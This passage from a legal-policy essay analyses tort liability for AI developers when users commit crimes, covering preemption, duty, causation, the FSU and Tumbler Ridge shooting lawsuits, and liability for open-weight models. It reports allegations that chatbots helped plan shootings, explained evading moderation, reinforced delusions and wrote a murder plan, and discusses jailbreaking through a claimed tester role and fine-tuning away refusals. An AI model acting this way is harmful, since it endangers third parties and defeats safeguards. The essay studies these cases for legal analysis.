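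The Institute for Law & AI objects more broadly that any standard written in advance requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree deeply about the risks of AI. Damages depend on injuries that have already occurred, so courts can award them without settling that disagreement. This argument is more convincing for strict liability than for negligence, where a jury still has to decide what risk was reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in Lawfare, would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they want tort law to apply at least until meaningful regulation exists.

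### What the victim gets

If the developer is certified and has full immunity, the retail chain can recover only the subscriber's $20,000. Ball criticises tort law as wasteful, citing estimates that only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims. On that estimate, the chain would keep roughly $25 million of a $50 million award. He notes that the federal vaccine scheme delivers a much larger share to injured people, but that scheme pays them from a fund, which his proposal lacks.

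The best argument for immunity is therefore that it would prevent enough break-ins to make up for the ones that go uncompensated. That is possible if the certifiers' standards are demanding, but developers who met the same standards could instead be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The chain could then still recover damages if it proved that the developer had carelessly omitted a safeguard. Developers would have less certainty, so fewer might volunteer for certification. Illinois avoided that problem by making its audits compulsory.

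### When federal law displaces state claims

Congress could also protect developers by overriding, or preempting, state tort law. This can leave a victim with no claim unless Congress provides a new one. The RISE Act's immunity would expressly apply to state-law claims, except those for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

A statute can have the same effect without mentioning lawsuits. Suppose Congress barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on the development of AI models. If an Illinois jury then found a developer negligent for failing to screen its users' requests, the developer would argue that the verdict amounted to a state requirement to screen them. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst during surgery. It held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred negligence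 and strict liability claims over a device that federal regulators had approved.

Different wording can produce the opposite result. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a motorboat's engine after his wife fell from the boat and was killed by the propeller. Federal law barred any differing state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the court held that this did not block his suit. The statute also had a savings clause, which preserved claims under judge-made law.

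The White House's March 2026 framework leaves it unclear whether state courts could still award damages for misuse. The Senate draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws and impose a federal duty of care. If "AI laws" meant only statutes written for AI, the retail chain could still sue for ordinary negligence, but California's ban on the autonomy defence would be at risk, as would any ARCH Act a state adopted. If the phrase also covered court judgments about how to build a model, the chain's claim would depend on whether Congress let private victims enforce the federal duty.

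Hashim reports in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has offered mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. If the moratorium covered tort claims, the deal would resemble a national version of the SB 3444 bargain, in which developers gain protection in return for publishing information. Hashim argues that the offer became untenable once Illinois passed SB 315, because safety advocates would now expect any federal deal to include outside audits.

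*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states have continued to legislate although President Trump warned them in late 2025 not to regulate AI. A president's warning does not displace a state's negligence law, but Congress can pass a statute that does. The simplest way for Congress to override state AI statutes without taking away the retail chain's right to sue would be to include a savings clause for state tort claims.

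## When a user commits the harm: foreseeability and causation in court

Even if Congress leaves state tort law alone, the retail chain may lose its case before trial. A judge may hold that the developer owed no duty of care to a stranger. The chain may fail to show that the model made any difference, because the subscriber could have found the same help elsewhere. Or the court may treat the subscriber's crime as the only legal cause of the loss. Victims of two mass shootings are now litigating these questions against OpenAI in federal courts in Florida and California.

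### Whether the developer owed the victim a duty

Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so a judge can dismiss a case for lack of one at the first stage. Under the American Law Institute's current restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care, but judges can decline to impose that duty for a whole class of cases when a general principle or policy justifies it.

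Two of its examples show why they might. A car dealer need not check buyers' licences, and someone who puts up an eye-catching display beside a road owes no duty to people hurt when a passing driver stares at it. Accidents are foreseeable in both cases, but the state already licenses drivers, and drivers are supposed to watch the road. If judges recognised duties in these cases, juries could second-guess every car sale and every shop window.

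AI developers would like judges to treat them like car dealers, because they sell one general-purpose product to millions of people and cannot investigate them all. The comparison is fair when a user gives no sign of what he intends, but much weaker once he has described his plan to a model on the developer's own servers. If a customer told a dealer that he wanted a car to run someone over, the dealer could hardly defend the sale by saying that dealers need not check licences.

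The way a victim frames the claim also matters. The general duty covers risks that the defendant's own conduct creates. People ordinarily have no duty to protect someone from a third party, or to report that third party to the police, unless they have a special relationship with one of the two. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

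Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case if they argue that the model's answers added to the danger, rather than only that the developer failed to report it. Developers have an interest in presenting the case as only a failure to report.

### Whether the model made a difference

The but-for test is hard to pass when the user had alternatives. If the user could have got the same help within minutes from a search engine, a manual or a rival's model, the harm might have happened even if the developer's model had refused.

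If courts applied this test strictly, each of several careless developers could escape liability by pointing to the others. They relax it when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. That exception doesn't quite fit here, because both fires reached the house, but the rival's model never answered the user. A victim would need evidence about this user, such as logs showing that he gave up on other plans when the model refused to help.

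The test is easiest to meet when the model did work that the user couldn't have done himself. If the subscriber had no hacking skills and an agent ran the whole attack on the retail chain, the developer could still argue that another company's agent would have done the same, but it would have to convince the court.

### Whether the user's crime breaks the chain

In older cases, courts often treated a deliberate crime as a new cause that relieved everyone who had acted earlier of responsibility. Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law, if the defendant's conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime doesn't excuse the defendant. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977), a thief stole a rental car that Avis had left unattended with the key in the ignition, then injured someone with it.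 Florida's highest court let the injured person's suit against Avis proceed.

A developer's liability depends largely on how precisely it must have foreseen the crime. OpenAI could easily foresee that one of its hundreds of millions of users would try to plan a shooting, but it would be much harder to foresee that a particular user would attack a particular place. Foreseeing the general risk should be enough for a claim that the model lacked a sensible safeguard, since a safeguard applies to every user. A claim that the company should have warned the police requires foresight about a particular user, because the company must have someone to report.

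### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and seriously wounded five at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) names a student, Phoenix Ikner, as the gunman and sues him too. Its account of his conversations with ChatGPT draws on chat logs that Florida law enforcement obtained. It makes these allegations, which no court has tested:

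- Over several months Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. It advised him to see a therapist, but gave him a suicide hotline only twice in response to many questions about suicide.
- In the month before the attack they discussed earlier school shootings, including one at Florida State in 2014.
- He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns. ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them.
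- He asked how many victims it would take to make the national news. ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths, or five to six victims in all, would usually be enough.
- He asked when the student union was busiest, and it said weekday lunchtimes, from 11:30 to 1:30. The shooting began at about 11:57 on a Thursday.
- On the day itself he asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State and what would happen to the gunman. ChatGPT answered both questions, and nobody at OpenAI reviewed the conversation.

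A journalist or a worried student might ask any one of these questions. The complaint argues that the whole sequence would have alarmed "any thinking human", and that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". It notes that ChatGPT could remember earlier chats, because days before the attack the chatbot mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have used that memory to recognise a pattern of risk across conversations and refer those conversations to a human moderator, who could have decided whether to call the police.

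Joshi claims negligence, gross negligence, and product liability for ChatGPT's design and for failure to warn. She argues that OpenAI owed a duty to anyone its product might foreseeably endanger, and that it took on a special duty to the public when it adopted the mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. The second argument is weak. Courts usually enforce a voluntary promise of protection only if it increased the danger or someone relied on it, and Chabba, a food-service executive visiting the campus, had no evident reason to rely on OpenAI's charter.

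Causation is the harder part of her case. According to her complaint, Ikner used ChatGPT's instructions to load and operate a shotgun, but it failed to fire, and he went back to his car for a handgun. The advice about the shotgun therefore seems to have contributed little to the deaths. As a student at the university, he could probably have guessed without ChatGPT that the union was busy at lunchtime. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and emboldened him, which would help her case more, but in the exchanges it quotes at length, ChatGPT answers factual questions.

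She could also argue that a human reviewer would have prevented the attack. Ikner didn't ask about a shooting at Florida State until the day of the attack, and he reached the campus car park about an hour before it began. A reviewer would have had little time to read the chats and persuade the police to find him. The earlier conversations would have given a reviewer much more time, but they were more ambiguous.

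OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi responded by appealing to general foreseeability, saying that the company knew "it was only a matter of time before it happened again". Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a motion to dismiss one of the Florida State suits, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The first argument concerns particular foreseeability, and the second concerns both duty and causation.

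A widow told the federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the complaint, Joshi also argues against a possible defence under Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post, on the ground that ChatGPT writes its own answers. As far as public reports show, the court has not ruled on the motion to dismiss.

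More plaintiffs have followed. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Elizabeth Mall's complaint of the same title were filed in the same court as Joshi's suit and also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

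### Florida's lawsuit and proposed law

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the chat logs. "[I]f ChatGPT were a person," he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." On 1 June 2026 he also filed a civil suit in state court. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes it as the first by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings.

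The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's carelessness and false assurances "aided and abetted" mass shooters, among other harms. Its legal claims differ from Joshi's. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, calls ChatGPT a public nuisance (an interference with the safety or rights of the public at large), and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told consumers about safety, so Florida could win it without proving that OpenAI owed a duty to Chabba or that ChatGPT caused his death. A win for the state would therefore not settle whether his family can recover damages.

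The state's case has produced one procedural ruling, a federal judge's September decision to send it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopted further safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would go far beyond any damages a victim could win.

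Uthmeier also wants a new statute. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the proposal builds on Florida's accomplice law, which treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. The statute would cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, and would punish those that leave known loopholes open. A court could suspend a convicted company's business. In September the proposal was still at an early stage.

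Accomplice law normally requires that the helper meant the crime to succeed. A shop assistant who sells a rope to a murderer isn't an accomplice if he knew nothing about the plan. If courts applied the Florida statute by looking only at a chatbot's words, the company could be guilty of a crime that nobody there intended or knew about. That would be a harsher standard than negligence. Punishing companies for loopholes they knew about is easier to defend, because it depends on what people at the company knew and failed to do.

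### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Another 27 were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI knew far more about her than it apparently knew about Ikner. It had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), which draws on earlier Wall Street Journal reporting.

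Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Their claims brought the total over the attack to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

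OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues, among other things, that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the court agrees, it may never decide whether OpenAI owed a duty. OpenAI also denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn.

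There is a good argument for that denial. A therapist has a few dozen patients and the training to judge which threats are serious. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. If the developer reported everyone the filter flagged, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports along with the 90 true ones. Many of those reported would be novelists, or people who had told the chatbot about violent thoughts because they wanted help.

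The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs don't need a duty that broad. A court could require a warning only when the developer's staff have read the conversations and found a credible threat. Human review would remove most of the false reports, but a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts. Even this narrower duty might not cover the case, because *Tarasoff* protects people whom the therapist could identify as targets, and descriptions of gun violence do not necessarily point to one school.

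The plaintiffs must also show that a warning in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. They would need evidence of what the Canadian police could and would have done, such as searching for weapons.

The conversations matter to both sides. According to IT之家, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to evade OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her related requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be true, and a jury would care most about the requests ChatGPT did not refuse.

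The plaintiffs also claim that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI says she disliked the new version, wrote that she would switch to another AI tool, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. That would support the argument that ChatGPT made little difference. But OpenAI's account also implies that she was still using ChatGPT months after the company had banned her, which raises the question of how hard it tried to keep her out.

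In early December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the conversations with only small redactions. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on stored communications, but she noted that neither the Canadian police nor any provincial body had asked for secrecy. The ruling concerned public access to the evidence, and the motions to dismiss were still pending.

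### When users harm themselves

Many of the other lawsuits involve users who harmed themselves. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) counted both kinds together in September. Ramakrishnan places *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* in the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models.

In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. In May 2025, a Florida judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to accept the defendants' free-speech defence. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, and accepted that releasing it could create a duty to guard against foreseeable harm. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed these rulings.

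The rulings on speech and on product status should help Joshi, because neither depends on who was hurt. They came from a trial court, so the judge in her case need not follow them, but both cases apply Florida law. The ruling on duty helps her less. The boy in *Garcia* was the company's customer, and the company could see what he told its chatbot, whereas Chabba had no dealings with OpenAI.

Courts have traditionally treated a suicide, like a crime, as breaking the chain of causation, but they have made exceptions where the defendant helped bring about the person's state of mind. A victim of violence could make a similar argument if a chatbot had fed the attacker's delusions, but would have to persuade the court to extend the exception from a vulnerable user to a criminal one.

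In *Raine*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him while OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The case is useful to victims of violence mainly because its facts show how a plaintiff can use a company's monitoring records as evidence that it knew of a danger. The mother in *Garcia* told the U.S. Senate that chatbots have a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). A company that keeps such a profile to personalise its answers will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have noticed a user in crisis.

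One pair of lawsuits covers both kinds of harm. A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case go ahead because the mother's case might not resolve it, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty. If both courts decide that question, their rulings will show how much it matters that the son used ChatGPT and his mother never did.

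A later suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's false belief that her husband was abusive and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the logs support this, the plaintiff would find it easier than Joshi to show that the model made a difference, because the woman could not have found a plan for that particular murder in a library.

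Sexual images raise fewer doubts about causation because the model itself makes the harmful image. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her that users had made with Grok. A user still has to ask for such an image, but the developer of a hosted model can block the request.

### The evidence that would matter most

The retail chain's case would depend heavily on what the developer's records contained. A general question about how hackers enter corporate networks would give the developer little warning, and the developer could argue that anyone can find the information in its answer. If the subscriber had named the chain and asked how to get past its defences, the developer could not say that the target was unforeseeable.

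A flag on the account would help the chain's case more if an employee had read it. An automated flag shows that the developer could have noticed the danger, but a single flag among thousands of false alarms proves little. If a security analyst had recommended closing the account and a manager had overruled her, the chain could point to a decision by an identifiable person. The chain could also show causation more easily than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because closing the account would have cut off the agent directly, whereas a call to the police prevents harm only if the police act.

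Encouragement would matter less to the chain's case than to the families'. A lonely user may become violent partly because a chatbot approves of his ideas, but a thief who expects to make $200,000 doesn't need approval to act. It matters more to the chain's case whether the agent gave the subscriber an explanation he could have read elsewhere or carried out the attack for him.

The developer's safeguards could help either side. The model's repeated refusals of the subscriber's requests are evidence of care. But if it complied as soon as he claimed to be a security tester, or if he could open a new account an hour after the developer closed his old one, the refusals would suggest that the developer recognised the danger and relied on a safeguard that anyone could get around.

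## What liability would do to open models and small developers

Most of the evidence that could help the retail chain exists only because the developer runs the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no account to close, no flagged conversations to hand over and no way to withdraw the model. Many researchers, investors and politicians believe that such a developer would stop publishing if it had to pay for misuse, and that small companies would then lose models they could not afford to train themselves.

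### How a small risk could stop a release

A developer that hosts its model and starts to worry about break-ins can screen requests, retrain the model or raise its prices. None of this works on downloaded copies. The developer of an open model can be sued for as long as people use those copies, and the only decision it fully controls is whether to publish the model.

A developer that releases its model's weights may also earn very little from doing so, since anyone can download the model for free. Suppose a company expects a release to bring it $400,000 in consulting work, while outsiders would gain $20 million from the free model. If the company sees a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment, its expected cost is $500,000, so it withholds the weights, and outsiders lose a benefit forty times the expected harm. A developer selling access to a hosted model could have recovered the $500,000 through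 its prices.

Insurance may not solve the problem. Ramakrishnan argues that people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that the risk is hard to foresee and therefore hard to insure. California's highest court reasoned similarly in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it refused to hold a manufacturer liable for harm caused by other companies' products used with its own.

But some companies release open models partly for commercial reasons. When Meta published its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had already saved billions of dollars by giving away its data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. A company that expects to benefit commercially from releasing a model has more to lose by withholding it, so deterring the release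 would take a larger legal risk.

### The retail chain and a downloaded model

Suppose the hacker downloads the model's weights instead of subscribing. He fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, runs the altered copy on his own computer and uses it to break into the retail chain, which loses the same $50 million.

A strict liability rule with no exception for open models would still make the developer pay. Under negligence, the court would look mainly at what the developer did before publishing, and the chain's best argument would probably be about testing. Developers know that users can remove refusals, so a developer that tested only the version that refuses would have learned little about the version criminals would use. If the developer did test the model without refusals and found that the model could carry out an attack alone, the court would have to decide whether publishing it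 was reasonable at all.

The chain of liability might never reach the developer, because no account links the hacker to the model and the proof that he used it is on his own computer, which the police may never find. A developer of open models would probably lose fewer cases than those who raise the objection assume, although fear of a single $50 million verdict may still change its plans.

The alteration would not necessarily excuse the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that receives a model's weights under a contract and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to be misdiagnosed. He doubts any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. But a developer that offers weights to everyone has good reason to expect that someone will remove the model's refusals.

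Product liability might not apply to models released for free, because it covers only commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release could count as commercial if the developer meant it to promote its other business, but almost certainly not otherwise. Negligence has no such limit. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that open release deserves no immunity, and compares such immunity to the discredited doctrine that once protected charities from tort claims. A charity whose driver runs over a pedestrian has to pay damages, however much good the charity does. This is a convincing argument against full immunity, but it leaves open how much care a court should expect from someone who gives away something useful.

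### The fight over SB 1047

These questions dominated the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. Opposition grew over the summer. According to Fortune (2024), the critics included a16z, the startup investor Y Combinator, Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill.

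The July version covered altered copies as well as the original model. A developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, and violations could cost it up to 10% of what it spent on training. Understanding AI pointed out that Meta probably couldn't stop people from fine-tuning its refusals away, so the only way to comply might be to publish nothing. The bill wouldn't have covered the models Meta had just released, since the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the threshold was 10²⁶, so the worry was about the next generation.

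Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, "My goal is not to shut down open source." Some of his supporters were less concerned about that possibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that if the bill stopped a release, the developer should not have been planning it.

Li argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development", partly because developers would have to be able to shut their models down, and nobody would build on a model that might stop working (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same objection in a letter to Wiener that August, and predicted that if original developers were held responsible for downstream misuse, their "natural response" would be to stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Mozilla feared that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few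 large companies (LexisNexis, *Controversial California AI safety bill*). *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to the governor, warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

The complaint about shutdowns was weak by then, at least for downloaded models, because the July version already limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept that limit. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could lower the $10 million figure and that different people's spending would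 not be combined to reach it.

A startup that spent $200,000 adapting an open model would therefore have had no duties under the bill. The original developer, however, would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model posed no unreasonable risk. The wording is muddled, but the drafters evidently meant "derivative" to include copies altered for less than $10 million, and stripping out refusals costs far less than that. The amendments protected small developers from direct duties but left Meta responsible for the kind of alteration it had most reason to fear.

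Li had also written that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse, and that no developer could predict every use of its model. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that this did not match his understanding of the bill and that she offered too little as an alternative. Li was right that an original developer could be liable under the final text for what others did, but this applied only if the developer had been careless. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody found out how Meta would have responded.

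### Released weights under the ARCH Act and EU law

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes, has a separate clause for released weights that makes the developer strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment of the weights, or of any model derived from them, within five years of release. The general rule for other models has neither the foreseeability condition nor the five-year limit.

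On its face, the clause is more lenient toward open release than toward hosting. But it doesn't say it replaces the general rule, so a victim in the sixth year could argue that the general rule still applies. a16z recommends a similar cut-off, a fixed period after a product's release beyond which nobody can sue.

The act's exemptions increase the pressure on the original developer. A person who removes a model's refusals is not liable under the act unless he is a frontier developer, and neither is a company that hosts the altered copy. Universities are exempt too. The publisher of the weights is therefore responsible for changes it did not make and cannot reverse. The argument that liability discourages open releases applies almost fully here, but only to catastrophes.

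The European Union's Product Liability Directive takes nearly the opposite approach and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects rather than the volunteers who wrote it, so victims can still sue a defendant, usually one with revenue.

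The exemption applies only to non-commercial supply. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other products might also fall outside the exemption. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that European software liability covers neither open-source software nor AI systems, but it does cover AI systems, as well as open-source software that is supplied commercially.

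### More care before an irreversible step

The best reply to the chilling argument is that a developer that cannot correct a model after publishing it should check it more carefully beforehand. Suppose a $1 million test has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that the developer could then fix. If the developer hosts the model, it would otherwise notice and repair the flaw after $10 million of damage, so the test saves an expected $500,000 and is not worth its cost. If the developer publishes the weights, the damage would reach $100 million, so the test saves an expected $5 million and skipping it would be careless.

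Developers can also publish some components of a system and withhold others, which is why Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise the premise that AI is either "open" or "closed". A developer could publish a smaller model and host the larger one, or give the operators of power grids and banks six months to repair their software using a model before publishing its weights. A court could ask whether a developer had considered such steps.

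Publishing a dangerous model will sometimes still be justified. Ramakrishnan's point that one more release may help defenders more than attackers applies to open models too. He cites a 2024 statement by the US cybersecurity agency that security experts generally think the benefits of open-sourcing security tools outweigh the harms. He adds that open release helps independent safety research and may reduce the privacy risks and concentration of power that a wholly closed industry could create.

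The comparison with security tools may not hold, and Ramakrishnan himself calls AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned in October 2026 of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models, according to Kahn. OpenAI competes with those models, but Altman may still be right. Strict liability is a poor fit for open models in particular because, unlike negligence, it doesn't let a court consider whether a particular release helps attackers or defenders more.

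### Counting only the added risk

A court could also focus on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. An early version of SB 1047 did this by covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin gives an example where the exclusion wouldn't apply, a model that combines obscure virology papers into a method for releasing a bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person couldn't put them together.

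Calvin also explains that an original developer would not have been responsible if a criminal could have made the dangerous model just as easily from scratch. This answers much of the objection, because a developer whose model adds little to what is already on the internet would face little risk of liability.

Marginal risk is more useful for judging a release than for deciding which victims to pay. Suppose existing models lead to 100 break-ins a year and a new release raises the number to 102. If each break-in costs $50 million, the release adds $100 million of harm a year, which may well be enough to make the release careless. But if criminals used the new model in all 102 cases, 100 of the victims would have suffered anyway, and nobody can tell which two would not. Each victim, including the retail chain, could show only about a 2% chance that the release had caused its loss, so all of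 them would fail the but-for test.

Each open release also raises the baseline of risk against which the next one is compared, so a series of developers could each add a small risk without any of them being liable for the total.

### Licences and use policies

A developer that has lost technical control of a model can still try to keep some legal control, through a licence that forbids certain uses or an acceptable use policy that bans, for example, cyberattacks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the repository Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had a use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. More popular models did not have fuller safety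 documentation.

Even where a usage policy exists, it may not bind anyone. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to but users never accept. A permissive licence may also override a separate policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, for example, but their licences permit nearly everything and their documentation doesn't mention the policy. Open-source licences also depend on copyright, which may not cover weights because the law requires a human author. If a policy does bind users, the developer usually can't find out when they break it.

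Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models, standard use policies, and safety cards that would disclose which earlier models influenced a new one and how it behaves in safety tests. A hospital or software company that wants to use a model responsibly could use these documents as guidance. They would not stop the hacker who attacked the retail chain, who was already prepared to commit a crime. In court, a licence that banned hacking might help the chain a little by showing that the developer had foreseen such misuse.

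European law may discourage developers from restricting how their models are used. The directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, change and share. A non-commercial developer that forbids the use of its model for weapons research might therefore lose an exemption it would keep if it permitted every use.

### Whether liability favours large firms

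a16z warns of a "liability cartel", in which only a few established companies can afford the lawsuits and startups stay out of the market. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If defending a case costs $2 million, a startup with $5 million in the bank loses 40% of its money even if it wins. A company with billions in revenue barely notices. The firm wants lawmakers to avoid duties that large companies can meet much more easily than small ones, and suggests caps on damages.

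Few startups come close to the thresholds in SB 1047 or the ARCH Act, which addresses much of the concern about small developers. Ordinary negligence law has no threshold, so a startup that fine-tunes a model and sells it can already face a claim. But what counts as reasonable care depends partly on how dangerous the product is.

A startup can't lose more than it has. If a startup with $5 million faces a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment, its expected loss is $50,000, compared with $500,000 for a competitor rich enough to pay in full. By this calculation, liability burdens the large firm more, though the startup's founders may still worry about losing their whole company.

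Thresholds don't help startups that depend on a large company's free model. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups and researchers around the world to build mainly on open tools, because these are cheap and easy to modify. Both write for a16z, which invests in such startups, but Lina Khan also said in 2024, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, that open-weight models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. If liability led Meta or Google to stop publishing their models, these startups would have to rent models from the firms they compete with. This argument is better than the one about legal fees, but it doesn't show that every open release is good for competition. As Nobel and colleagues note, the technology giants can also use openness to entrench their power.

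### The evidence for a chilling effect

There is little evidence from AI. Nearly everything critics wrote about SB 1047 was a prediction, and the bill never took effect. Lofgren called the danger "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. But by her own account, Meta was reacting to Europe's precautionary rules. Its decision shows that a company will withhold a model from a market for legal reasons, but it is weak evidence about the effects of liability for what users do.

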